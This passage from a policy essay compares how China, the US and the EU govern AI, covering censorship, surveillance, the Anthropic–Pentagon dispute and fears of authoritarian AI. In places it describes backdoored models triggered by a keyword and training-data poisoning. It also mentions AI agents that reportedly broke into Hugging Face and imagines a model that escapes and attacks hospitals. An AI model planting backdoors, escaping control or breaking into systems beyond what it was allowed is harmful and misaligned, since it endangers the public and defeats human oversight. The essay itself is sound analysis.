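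The six risks do not include loss of control, which dominates the American debate. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, said in a story carried by Infobae that Beijing would never trade political security for an international safety deal.

But the list also counts against the strongest version of the argument. Only its first item is mainly about the party's hold on power, and other political systems share even part of that concern. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of a fake video of Xi making an announcement he never made. A fake video of a Canadian prime minister could cause chaos in the same way. The item on leaks is also an ordinary worry. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that the Chinese company Moonshot was passing its users' queries, some with confidential data, to Claude. Chen also numbered safety and political security separately,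 which would be hard to do if they were inseparable.

Chen's list also reflects a spy chief's job. Twelve days earlier, Wang had listed five risks in a different order: unreliable technology, loss of control, AI agents, misuse, and technological hegemony. Wang raised political concerns only in remarks on illegal information and values infiltration, both near the end. Chen is a minister and Wang is deputy head of a bureau, so Chen's order is probably the better guide to which aim would take priority if the two conflicted. Wang's may better reflect what the regulator's technical staff work on.

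Chen's remedies are harder to classify as safety or political security measures than the risks he named. Infobae and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that he called for more party control, stronger security reviews and a supervision platform to monitor AI risks. A platform that detects a wave of automated accounts early could warn of a bank fraud or a protest.

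### Poisoned data as ideological infiltration

On 21 April 2026, five months before Chen's article, his ministry published a warning about data poisoning that showed how a technical fault becomes a political one. In data poisoning, an attacker adds bad examples, disguised as normal ones, to the data an AI model learns from.

Most of the warning reported in 聯合新聞網's *陸國安部警惕「AI投毒」 實施意識形態滲透* could have come from any computer-security agency. It describes a dishonest company that invents a product, floods the web with fake reviews written to attract AI systems, and waits for chatbots to repeat them as fact. It also describes a more skilled attacker who alters the model itself, through extra training or a plug-in, so that it behaves normally until a certain keyword appears and then gives a planted answer.

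The ministry then listed three harms. The first was to political and ideological security. Hostile foreign forces, it said, might use the same channels to plant political rumours, smear the party and government, and carry out ideological infiltration. The second was the corruption of official data. The last was harm to people who buy shoddy food or medicine on a chatbot's advice, who are the most likely victims of the fake reviews.

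This is better evidence than Chen's list that the two aims cannot be separated, because here they share one technical category. A fake review and a foreign newspaper's true report of a corruption scandal can enter a model in the same way. Fact-checking can catch the review but not the report, which has to be checked against what the party allows. The ministry told AI operators to verify where their training data comes from and keep it traceable, which can help keep out both fake reviews and foreign reporting.

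People who prepare training data also handle safety and political security together. In China Youth Daily's *数据攻防战里的矛与盾* (2026), a data labeller called Jiang Cheng describes building a language model for which few online texts exist. Foreign models gave ambiguous answers on ethnic questions, so the team looked for official sources. The team also scores its data on grammar, relevance, values, factual accuracy and *anquan*, a word that can mean either "safety" or "security".

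Jiang's team includes politics in its quality control, but it scores values separately from anquan (safety or security), so another developer could drop the values score and keep the other four. In the same story, Guan Xiaohong, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, explains that corrupting 2 to 3 per cent of a model's data may be enough to make it mistake a wolf for a sheep. Engineers in democracies would also need to know about this risk.

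### One regulator for speech and safety

The institutional argument rests on the CAC's roles rather than on the meaning of a word. The CAC is both a state regulator and the office of the party's cyberspace commission, which Xi chairs. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, put it in charge of online content across the country. It has since added AI to that work, and it guided the drafting of Framework 2.0, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

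In China, the same security review before a chatbot's launch covers both insults to the party and instructions for making explosives. An engineer who wants the product approved has no reason to care which is a "real" safety problem, because failing on either can delay the launch.

This affects where companies direct their effort. In April 2025 Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, published an account of its safety work that described training data tailored to Chinese regulations, a library of approved answers to common questions, and filters for everything else. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #20* concluded that the work was mostly about complying with Chinese rules and that the report did not discuss catastrophic risks. This is one company's report from early 2025, but it is what one would expect if the regulator that censors content also judges safety.

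A foreign government that helps the CAC test models better may also be helping it censor better. The newsletter found that Alibaba used many of the same techniques as Western companies, including attacking its own models to find weaknesses. It also described a study in which researchers at Beijing Foreign Studies University looked for the artificial neurons linked to China's "core socialist values" in a model and switched some off to see what changed. Western researchers use similar methods to look for signs of deception, so a tool that improves one kind of search would probably improve the other.

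### The reply from Chinese scientists

Defenders of separation answer that a technical risk can be real even when the regulator warning of it has mixed motives. The US Atomic Energy Commission, for example, both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to different agencies. Critics had good reason to distrust the commission's safety judgements, but reactors could still melt down. Similarly, the CAC may be a poor judge of AI safety and still list real dangers.

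Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in these dangers to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, not to the censors. Later advocates include Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

Such experts can describe the risks without mentioning the party. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, explained Framework 2.0's principle on loss of control in terms of human survival. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said the new material went beyond familiar topics like "harmful content", so he evidently distinguishes policing content from keeping AI under control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports both commentaries. Yet Wang also described the Framework's purpose in a single phrase as protecting national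 security, social stability and humanity's survival. Sheehan and Singer likewise found that the party remained as focused on content risks as ever while attention to technical risks grew.

China's national security doctrine may even help the scientists. It covers nearly everything, so it can include loss of control over AI, and a scientist who can call a risk a matter of national security is more likely to get a minister's attention. In February 2025 Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, argued in a party-run journal that existential risks from AI belong on the national security agenda. Two months later he told an audience at Alibaba that China and the United States could also work together on them.

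It is less clear whether the ministers are listening. The official accounts of the main sessions at China's 2025 World Internet Conference barely mentioned AI, and *AI Safety in China #24* concluded that experts, not top leaders, were driving the discussion of extreme risks there. But the CAC has since released Framework 3.0, which names loss of control as a core risk. Chen's article, which the regulator had published the day before, left loss of control out of its list of AI dangers.

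### Where political security would win

Safety and political security are much harder to separate in China's institutions than as ideas. Chen numbers the risks separately, Jiang scores them separately, and Hong writes about one without the other. But anyone who deals with the CAC on AI safety is also dealing with the censor. Beijing could change that without a change of regime by giving the technical work to a different body, though Chen's call for more party control points the other way.

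The doctrine's ranking of safety and political security matters only when the two aims conflict, and they don't on many technical risks, such as runaway AI and attacks on power grids. They are more likely to conflict after a failure, over who may know about it. If a Chinese model escaped and began attacking foreign hospitals, other governments would want to know within hours, but officials in Beijing might see the news itself as a threat to stability.

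In 2003 the Chinese Communist Party had strong reasons to contain SARS, but officials still hid the number of cases in Beijing for weeks, until a military doctor exposed them. The government then sacked the health minister and the city's mayor and began publishing far higher figures. Officials would face the same temptation to hide problems under an AI safety agreement that relies on prompt and honest incident reports. They would face less of it under an agreement that each side test its own models before release, at least until a test went badly wrong.

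## The case that regime type is the wrong dividing line

The two views so far disagree about China, but both assume that the kind of state matters most. Elected governments also set conditions on what chatbots say, and their police also scan faces in the street. Other critics would therefore sort AI concerns by what officials do with the technology and who can stop them.

Free elections in a country don't show what rules its police must follow when they use facial recognition. Suppose police in two cities point facial recognition cameras at a public square. In one city, officers need a judge's permission to look for someone and must delete every face that doesn't match. In the other, they can look for anyone and keep every face they record. A woman deciding whether to join a protest in the square would want to know which rules applied.

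Defenders of the regime distinction reply that the same practice does less damage in a democracy, because courts can strike it down, reporters can expose it, voters can remove the people behind it, and the law often confines it to a narrow purpose. The two sides are closer than they seem, since competitive elections and independent checks define a democracy. They disagree about whether those safeguards apply to AI in practice.

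### The American order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order bars federal agencies from buying large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, unless they follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The first requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

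One complaint behind the order is that an image generator depicted popes, Vikings and America's founders inaccurately, changing their race or sex. Any government would want its software to get such facts right.

But the order's idea of neutrality is one-sided. The only "dogma" it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Training a model to play down racism would also break the principle as written, but nothing in the order suggests that officials would look for this. The order is the critics' best evidence on speech because in it the head of an elected government lists ideas that AI should not promote.

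The reply is strongest on scope. The order binds federal agencies and, through their contracts, the companies that sell to them. A company that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system, but it can still offer the same model to everyone else. The American order thus covers the government's in-house tools but not services offered to the public, which is nearly the reverse of China's Interim Measures, where in-house tools are exempt.

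Enforcement also looks light. In December 2025 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, issued guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It directs companies seeking federal contracts to measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Hickok (2026) objected that this lets vendors evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny. Such light oversight is a weakness if the aim is better software, but it is reassuring to anyone who fears censorship. The guidance also expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it (Digital Policy Alert, *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*).

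Despite its narrow scope, the purchasing rule may affect what the public reads without banning anything. Training a large model is expensive, so a developer that wants federal customers may find it cheaper to change the model for everybody than to maintain a separate version. Nobody can tell from the order how often this happens, but researchers could compare models' answers from before and after March 2026, the deadline for agencies to revise their purchasing policies.

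### Europe's duties on large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act reaches public speech much more directly. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year. These risks include illegal content and harm to civic discourse and elections. The companies must then take reasonable and proportionate measures against them. For example, if a social network's algorithm keeps promoting a fake video of a candidate, the company might label the video or change the algorithm. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for failing to meet these requirements.

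"Civic discourse" is about as vague as "social stability" in Article 4 of China's Interim Measures. Disinformation can count as a risk even when it is legal, so a company that fears a huge fine might delete lawful posts. The Act also lets the Commission require platforms to take measures in a crisis, for up to three months at a time. The US and Europe can evidently recognise information control in each other's policies. Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee published a report calling the Act a foreign censorship threat in the same week that Trump signed his order on woke AI.

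Still, the Act lets people contest decisions in ways the Interim Measures do not. A platform that removes a post must tell the user why, and the user can complain to the platform, go to an independent dispute body or sue. Companies can challenge the Commission's fines in the EU's courts. The Act also doesn't make it an offence to criticise an official.

The first fine is also consistent with the reply. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. None of the charges concerned users' opinions. But this is only one case, and fines are a poor measure of the pressure that critics fear most, because a company that deletes too much isn't fined for it.

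### What Article 5 bans, and what police may still do

Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids using AI for repression, a ban that democracies would hardly need if they never wanted to use it that way. The article's bans have applied since February 2025, and its original text lists eight prohibited practices.

| Banned practice | Main limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques | Applies only if significant harm is likely |
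| Exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty | Applies only if significant harm is likely |
| Social scoring, or rating people by their behaviour or character | Applies if the score leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from a profile or personality traits alone | Police may use AI to support a human judgement based on facts linked to a crime |
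| Collecting faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases | Applies only to untargeted collection |
| Inferring emotions at work or in school | Medical and safety uses |
| Using biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or sexuality | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired data, including by police |
| Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Searches for certain victims and missing people, imminent threats, and suspects in serious crimes |

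The ban on social scoring in Article 5 of the EU AI Act protects people from European officials and companies, though commentators often associate the practice with China. For instance, it would stop a city council from cutting a family's housing benefit because of what the parents post online. Article 5 supports both sides of the debate over regime type, because elected governments are evidently tempted to use social scoring, but elected legislators can forbid their own officials to use it.

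The ban on live facial recognition has the most elaborate exceptions, and they come with the kind of limits that the reply relies on. Police may search for a suspect only if the crime is on a list of serious offences and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. They need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours, but if they are refused, they must stop and delete the data. Police can't use any of these exceptions until their country passes its own law allowing it.

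A much larger gap than the exceptions is that the Act does not apply at all to AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act would not stop an intelligence agency from doing all eight things in the table for those purposes. On paper, this exemption resembles the one in Russia's 2022 law on biometric data, whose restrictions do not cover intelligence, national security or law enforcement, as Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) note in *From Democracies to Autocracies*. The Russian exemption is broader because it includes ordinary police work.

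The bigger difference is whether people have legal recourse when the exemption applies. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights of Nikolay Glukhin, a peaceful protester whom Moscow police had tracked down with facial recognition. By then Russia had left the convention that the court enforces. Every EU member is still bound by it, so a European who learned that an intelligence agency had scanned her face could at least bring a case.

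Hungary is a good test because it is an autocracy subject to the AI Act. In March 2025 its parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify and fine people who attended. Identifying them live would seem to break Article 5, since joining a banned march falls far short of a serious crime. But police who compare photographs afterwards can argue that their search isn't live, and the Act treats searches of recorded images as high-risk instead of banning them. Sweden and Hungary have the same Article 5, so any difference in how their police behave must come from something else. That favours the reply, because a safeguard on paper needs a government willing to respect it or a court that can force it to.

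### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The reply about the order against woke AI was that a company can refuse the government's terms and lose only the sale. A dispute in 2026 tested that claim.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026).

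The Pentagon argued that a military must be free to use its tools for any lawful purpose and can't let a private supplier dictate operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that such restrictions create uncertainty about software on which missions depend. This position has a democratic case because voters choose the president who commands the armed forces, while nobody outside Anthropic chose its chief executive. Anthropic answered that the two uses were unsafe. The democratic case for its side is that "lawful" is a weak limit when the law has not caught up with what AI can do, such as combining millions of people's data.

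The Pentagon could have switched to another supplier, but the government went much further. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) describes this label as historically reserved for foreign adversaries. The government also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside military work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

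Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin froze the measures within a month and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no notice or hearing, and exceeded its powers under the law. The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) recounts that the entire justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memo assumed that Anthropic kept backdoor access to models it had already delivered, a claim the government later abandoned. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Lin also pointed out that Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology days before the designation. That proposal is hard to reconcile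 with a belief that the company was a saboteur.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, ruling 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. That law covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, because bad motives matter under the law applied there but not under this one.

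Under this reasoning, the Pentagon could apply the same label to any major developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic made a similar point on 13 October when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of late November, both rulings stand. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their Pentagon work, but the government-wide ban is no longer in force.

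The courts quickly changed what the government could do, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese AI company suing the People's Liberation Army and partly winning. But neither court decided whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Lin protected a company's right to criticise the government, which does not protect citizens from surveillance. The safeguard that dealt directly with surveillance was a contract clause, and the Pentagon removed it by dropping the supplier.

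Press freedom also played a part here, since the dispute became a national issue only after Anthropic went public. But reporters who cover the Pentagon are in court themselves. In November 2026 the same appeals court heard a challenge to a rule requiring them to have an escort inside the building. The rule had replaced a policy of withdrawing credentials over unwelcome reporting, and one judge described it as a wolf in sheep's clothing (Dreid, 2026, *Media Escort Rule 'Wolf In Sheep's Clothing'*).

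### Six surveillance systems in six countries

The most direct evidence on surveillance comes from Sania and colleagues, who compared six AI systems in countries ranging from liberal democracies to a closed autocracy. They followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state, using audits, procurement records, leaked screenshots, journalism and official statements. They looked for features that help with six authoritarian practices, such as weakening oversight or arresting people before they have done anything.

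| System | Where | What it does | Main problem | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Read licence plates for police, businesses and neighbourhoods | Vague search logs; informal sharing with federal agencies | Expanding |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for suspects among passers-by | Wide police discretion and little regulation | Expanding |
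| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Flagged possible welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often | City scrapped it |
| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Identified suspected militants as targets | Analysts spent about 20 seconds checking a target | Reportedly no longer in use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Combines personal data to flag people to police | Singles out Uyghurs for detention | Expanding |
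| Sfera | Moscow | Lets metro passengers pay by face | Police used it to detain 141 people over protests | Expanding |

The researchers expected these features to differ sharply between regimes, but they didn't. Weak oversight and the merging of databases appeared in both democracies and autocracies. The researchers also found that dispersed control carries a risk, which people who worry about an all-seeing state tend to miss. Flock's network belongs to thousands of separate customers, so no single office is responsible for it and no single decision could shut it down. A friendly local police officer can give federal agencies data that state law or a contract would otherwise keep from them.

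This is good evidence that regime type doesn't determine how governments build surveillance systems, but weak evidence against the reply. The researchers deliberately left for later the question of which features might prevent authoritarian outcomes, and the reply is about those features. They also compared designs without regard to scale or impact. A wrongly flagged welfare application in Amsterdam is a real injustice, but the system in Xinjiang helps send people to detention camps. Six cases, mostly documented in English and chosen because they were surveillance or policing systems, can't show how common such features are.

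The last column of the table is a better test of the reply. The only confirmed shutdown happened in a democracy. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck in a pilot with outside evaluators, and officials scrapped it when the data showed it did worse than the existing method, as the reply would predict. But the American and British systems are still growing, so democratic government made a shutdown possible but not likely. Secrecy doesn't closely follow regime type either. Investigators have published more about the technology behind the Xinjiang platform than about Flock's, which a private company keeps secret.

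### When the rating changes

Sania and colleagues listed the United States as a liberal democracy, as V-Dem did until its latest edition. The US score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Nord and colleagues calculate that a decline of this size took more than four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán and about a decade in India under Narendra Modi.

The reply depends on particular safeguards, so the parts of the score matter more than the total. Congress's power to restrain the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year, while the courts' power fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. That fits the Anthropic case, in which a judge blocked the president's ban. Freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73, its lowest level since the end of the Second World War. V-Dem scores elections only in years when a country holds them, so its 2025 election scores still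 reflect the 2024 vote. Its next edition will be the first to cover a national election held during Trump's second term.

These scores create a problem for anyone who sorts AI rules by regime type, although some of the experts behind them may be reacting to a president they dislike. The order against woke AI would have the same wording in a country with strong courts and in one with none. If American safeguards keep weakening, the order could become more dangerous even if its wording stays the same, and a list that classified it as "democratic" would not show this.

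For surveillance, it is better to ask who outside the executive can stop a system, and whether they ever have, than how the country is classified. Regime type is still a good guide to rules about speech. Article 4 of China's Interim Measures bars public chatbots from arguing for a different system of government, and none of the American or European rules described here do.

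## The case that authoritarian power over AI is a risk to everyone

Supporters of the fourth view count authoritarian power over AI among the shared risks, because advanced AI would make a dictatorship much harder to end and help it threaten people outside its borders.

The argument starts from a weakness of every dictatorship so far. A ruler can't personally read the mail, arrest the protesters and fire on the crowd, so he depends on thousands of people who might refuse. In Romania in December 1989, the army stopped shooting at demonstrators and joined them, and Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the same day after 24 years in power.

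Authoritarian rulers depend on police and soldiers, who may refuse to act against crowds that include their relatives. AI could remove that dependence, because armed drones and language models that read private messages have no such ties. Repression would also become cheaper. East Germany's secret police employed roughly 90,000 people full-time to watch a population of about 16 million, and software could do much of their reading and listening for the cost of the computers. A ruler who no longer needs willing police has less reason to fear that they will change sides, so his rule could last much longer.

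### Amodei's argument about a Chinese lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made this case most prominently. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he listed four tools that autocracies could use against their citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI strategy advisers. His main worry about the weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He thinks China has the clearest path to repression of this kind, because it is second only to the United States in AI and already uses AI surveillance against Uyghurs, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns Superintelligent AI Could Fuel a 'Totalitarian Nightmare'* reports.

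By September he was also calling for AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. But he argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, since those projects would otherwise overtake them.

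*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes two reasons Amodei fears AI projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. The first is that they could produce AI systems that don't do what their makers intend, a risk he says American companies are carefully preventing. The second is that, if the Chinese projects avoided this, they could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

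Only the military reason depends on how China is ruled. A careless developer is also dangerous in the United States, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from OpenAI. Amodei writes that Anthropic has had similar but less severe incidents.

This argument conflicts with the case for handling shared risks separately. If democracies can slow AI development only as far as their lead allows, fear of the Chinese government determines how much time anyone has to prevent loss of control. For example, an engineer who wants another year to test a model would need to know how far behind the nearest Chinese company is.

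Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the argument. It competes with Chinese developers and sells AI to governments, and Amodei wants tighter limits on chip sales to China. American companies have often used fear of China to advance their commercial interests. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting work on areas such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Amodei may still be right, but these interests are a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share them.

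### Unrest, police purchases and later protest

The best such evidence comes from Chinese police contracts. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition, whether the technology then reduces unrest, and whether the sellers get better at making AI.

The four economists took records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from a database of world news covering 2014 to 2020. They searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 between security agencies and facial-recognition companies. They then compared prefectures, the administrative level below the province, quarter by quarter.

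Unrest led police to buy more facial recognition, though a very large jump in unrest brought a moderate rise in purchases. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Judging by the study's summary figures, that is roughly 18 extra events followed by 0.7 extra contracts, compared with quarterly averages of 2.4 events and 1.7 contracts.

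A booming city might have more protests and more cameras without one causing the other. The economists used the weather to rule this out. On days when people are protesting somewhere in China, a thunderstorm affects whether a protest happens in a particular city, but otherwise gives the police there little reason to buy facial recognition. Purchases still rose by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations after unrest that the weather helped explain.

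Testing whether the technology worked was harder, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared prefectures when the weather favoured unrest. The same weather led to less unrest where police had already acquired more AI. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no such difference, which suggests that police use, rather than local wealth, reduced the unrest.

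The study also provides some evidence for the argument that AI can replace people who might refuse orders. Security agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. But the analysts in those jobs can also refuse orders, leak information or ignore what they see, so the ruler still depends on people, though on fewer of them.

Repression also helped the industry. The economists counted a contract as politically motivated if security agencies signed it after a quarter of above-median unrest. Two years after its first such contract, a company had produced about ten more software products (an increase of 49 per cent), including products for ordinary businesses. The regime buys AI to stay in power and its purchases improve the AI, a cycle the economists call an "AI-tocracy".

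They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability, and later events suggest that AI isn't enough to guarantee it. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against the government's Covid restrictions despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The study's data end in 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. The study is good evidence that one kind of AI makes protest less likely, but the claim that AI could make a regime permanent is still a forecast.

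### Exports of surveillance

The same economists provide evidence that the effects reach other countries. After winning a politically motivated contract, a company became three times as likely to start exporting. However, the economists found only 176 export deals among 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies.

A companion study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest at home. It did not find this pattern in AI imports from the United States or in Chinese exports of other advanced technologies.

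These imports also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but they may not have caused it. A president who is already dismantling the courts may well want more cameras. China also isn't the only seller. The deals in *AI-tocracy* include a German company's security system for a bridge in China and Israeli software for Brazil's federal police.

### Why AI may help autocrats less than they hope

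Repression distorts some of the information that a ruler would want AI to analyse. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, wrote a blog post about whether AI would lead to communism or to rule by a few technology companies. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* recounts that he broke off his description of communism because he worried it wouldn't get past the censors. A model trained on posts like this learns what people dare to write, which may be quite different from what they think.

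The political scientist Eddie Yang tested this idea with Chinese censorship data in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. He found that an AI censor became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased. It did worst in a crisis, when a ruler needs it most, because people suddenly wrote what they thought.

This limits some tools much more than others. A protester who can hide her opinions for years still can't easily hide her face from every camera on her way to work. Chinese authorities also seem to know that too much censorship would deprive them of information. Beraja and colleagues cite research showing that censors generally leave reports of local unrest alone, and an argument that Beijing learns from these reports what local officials would prefer to hide.

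The effects also depend on institutions. Founders have reason to invest less or leave if an autocrat can seize any company, and the economists say this could break the cycle. The cycle also occurs outside autocracies. American military research funding led to the internet, which greatly benefited business. How police may use the resulting tools depends on courts and legislators. The EU, for example, has banned most live facial recognition.

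### From repression at home to danger abroad

AI could entrench a dictatorship without endangering foreigners. An essay in the American magazine Current Affairs, quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, points out that being authoritarian is an internal characteristic of a country. The threat to others should be judged by whether a state is aggressive. Amodei himself accepts that the Chinese people would be the most likely victims of the party's AI.

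History supports this objection up to a point. Russia, an autocracy, invaded Ukraine in 2022, but elected governments invaded Iraq in 2003, and most autocracies aren't at war with anyone. However, AI could make war easier for the same reason it makes repression easier. A leader whose army consists of drones doesn't need to worry about mutinies or protests by the families of dead conscripts. Elected leaders would also be more tempted to go to war, but they would still have to face elections.

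Bauschard asks what China would be leading in. Even with the best model, a country needs minerals, factories, energy and trained crews to field drones. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China has more AI at work in factories and hospitals. Bauschard agrees that the United States shouldn't stop alone, but thinks Amodei never explains how a small lead in AI models becomes military domination. This seems to be the weakest part of Amodei's argument.

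Bauschard's other main objection is less convincing. He sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey Beijing. But Amodei presents these as alternatives, in which Chinese projects either lose control of their systems or keep control and gain military power.

Fear of a Chinese lead could also bring on the conflict it is meant to prevent. Bauschard, citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, writes that Beijing might act against Taiwan first if it believed American companies were about to gain a permanent advantage. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model of a two-country race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the more the winner stands to gain, the fewer agreements are rational for both sides. Telling Washington that a Chinese lead would end democracy therefore makes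 a deal harder to reach, even if the warning is true.

### Beijing's mirror argument

The Chinese government agrees that one country's dominance of AI would be dangerous, but it means the United States. TC260's Framework 3.0 lists this as a safety risk. Clause 2.1.4(c) describes "certain countries" using technological monopoly, export controls and other unilateral measures to hold back development and maliciously block the global AI supply chain, creating a prominent risk of losing access to chips, software, tools and services.

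The clause on export controls is oddly placed among the risks inherent in AI technology, directly after flaws in chips and faulty software components. Engineers can't fix an export control as they would a faulty component, because only a foreign government can lift it. A later clause warns that uneven AI development upsets the balance of power in cyberspace. Readers comparing Framework 3.0 with Western safety documents should therefore expect the Chinese document to cover trade and foreign policy.

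State media and ministries made the argument more bluntly after Amodei's September essay. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for preserving America's "monopolistic hegemony", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. It also argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI worldwide. China Daily compared the proposed coordination among American companies to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

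After American agencies accused Chinese developers of maliciously extracting the capabilities of models such as Claude, China's Commerce Ministry responded by accusing the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who thinks each country wants to prevent the other from establishing a "tech chokepoint" over it.

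Some Chinese engineers express a similar fear without the official vocabulary. In his blog post, Liu compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. ChinaTalk rightly calls the comparison abhorrent, but found overwhelming support for the post on Chinese technology forums. Comments on a censored internet are poor evidence of public opinion. Still, Liu's complaint was about a few companies keeping the best AI for themselves, a worry plenty of Americans share.

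A common reply is that American power is safer because American courts and voters can restrain it. That is a good reason for Americans to want their own government to lead in AI, but a much weaker one for anyone else, because American courts mostly protect people in the United States and Brazilian or Chinese citizens can't vote there.

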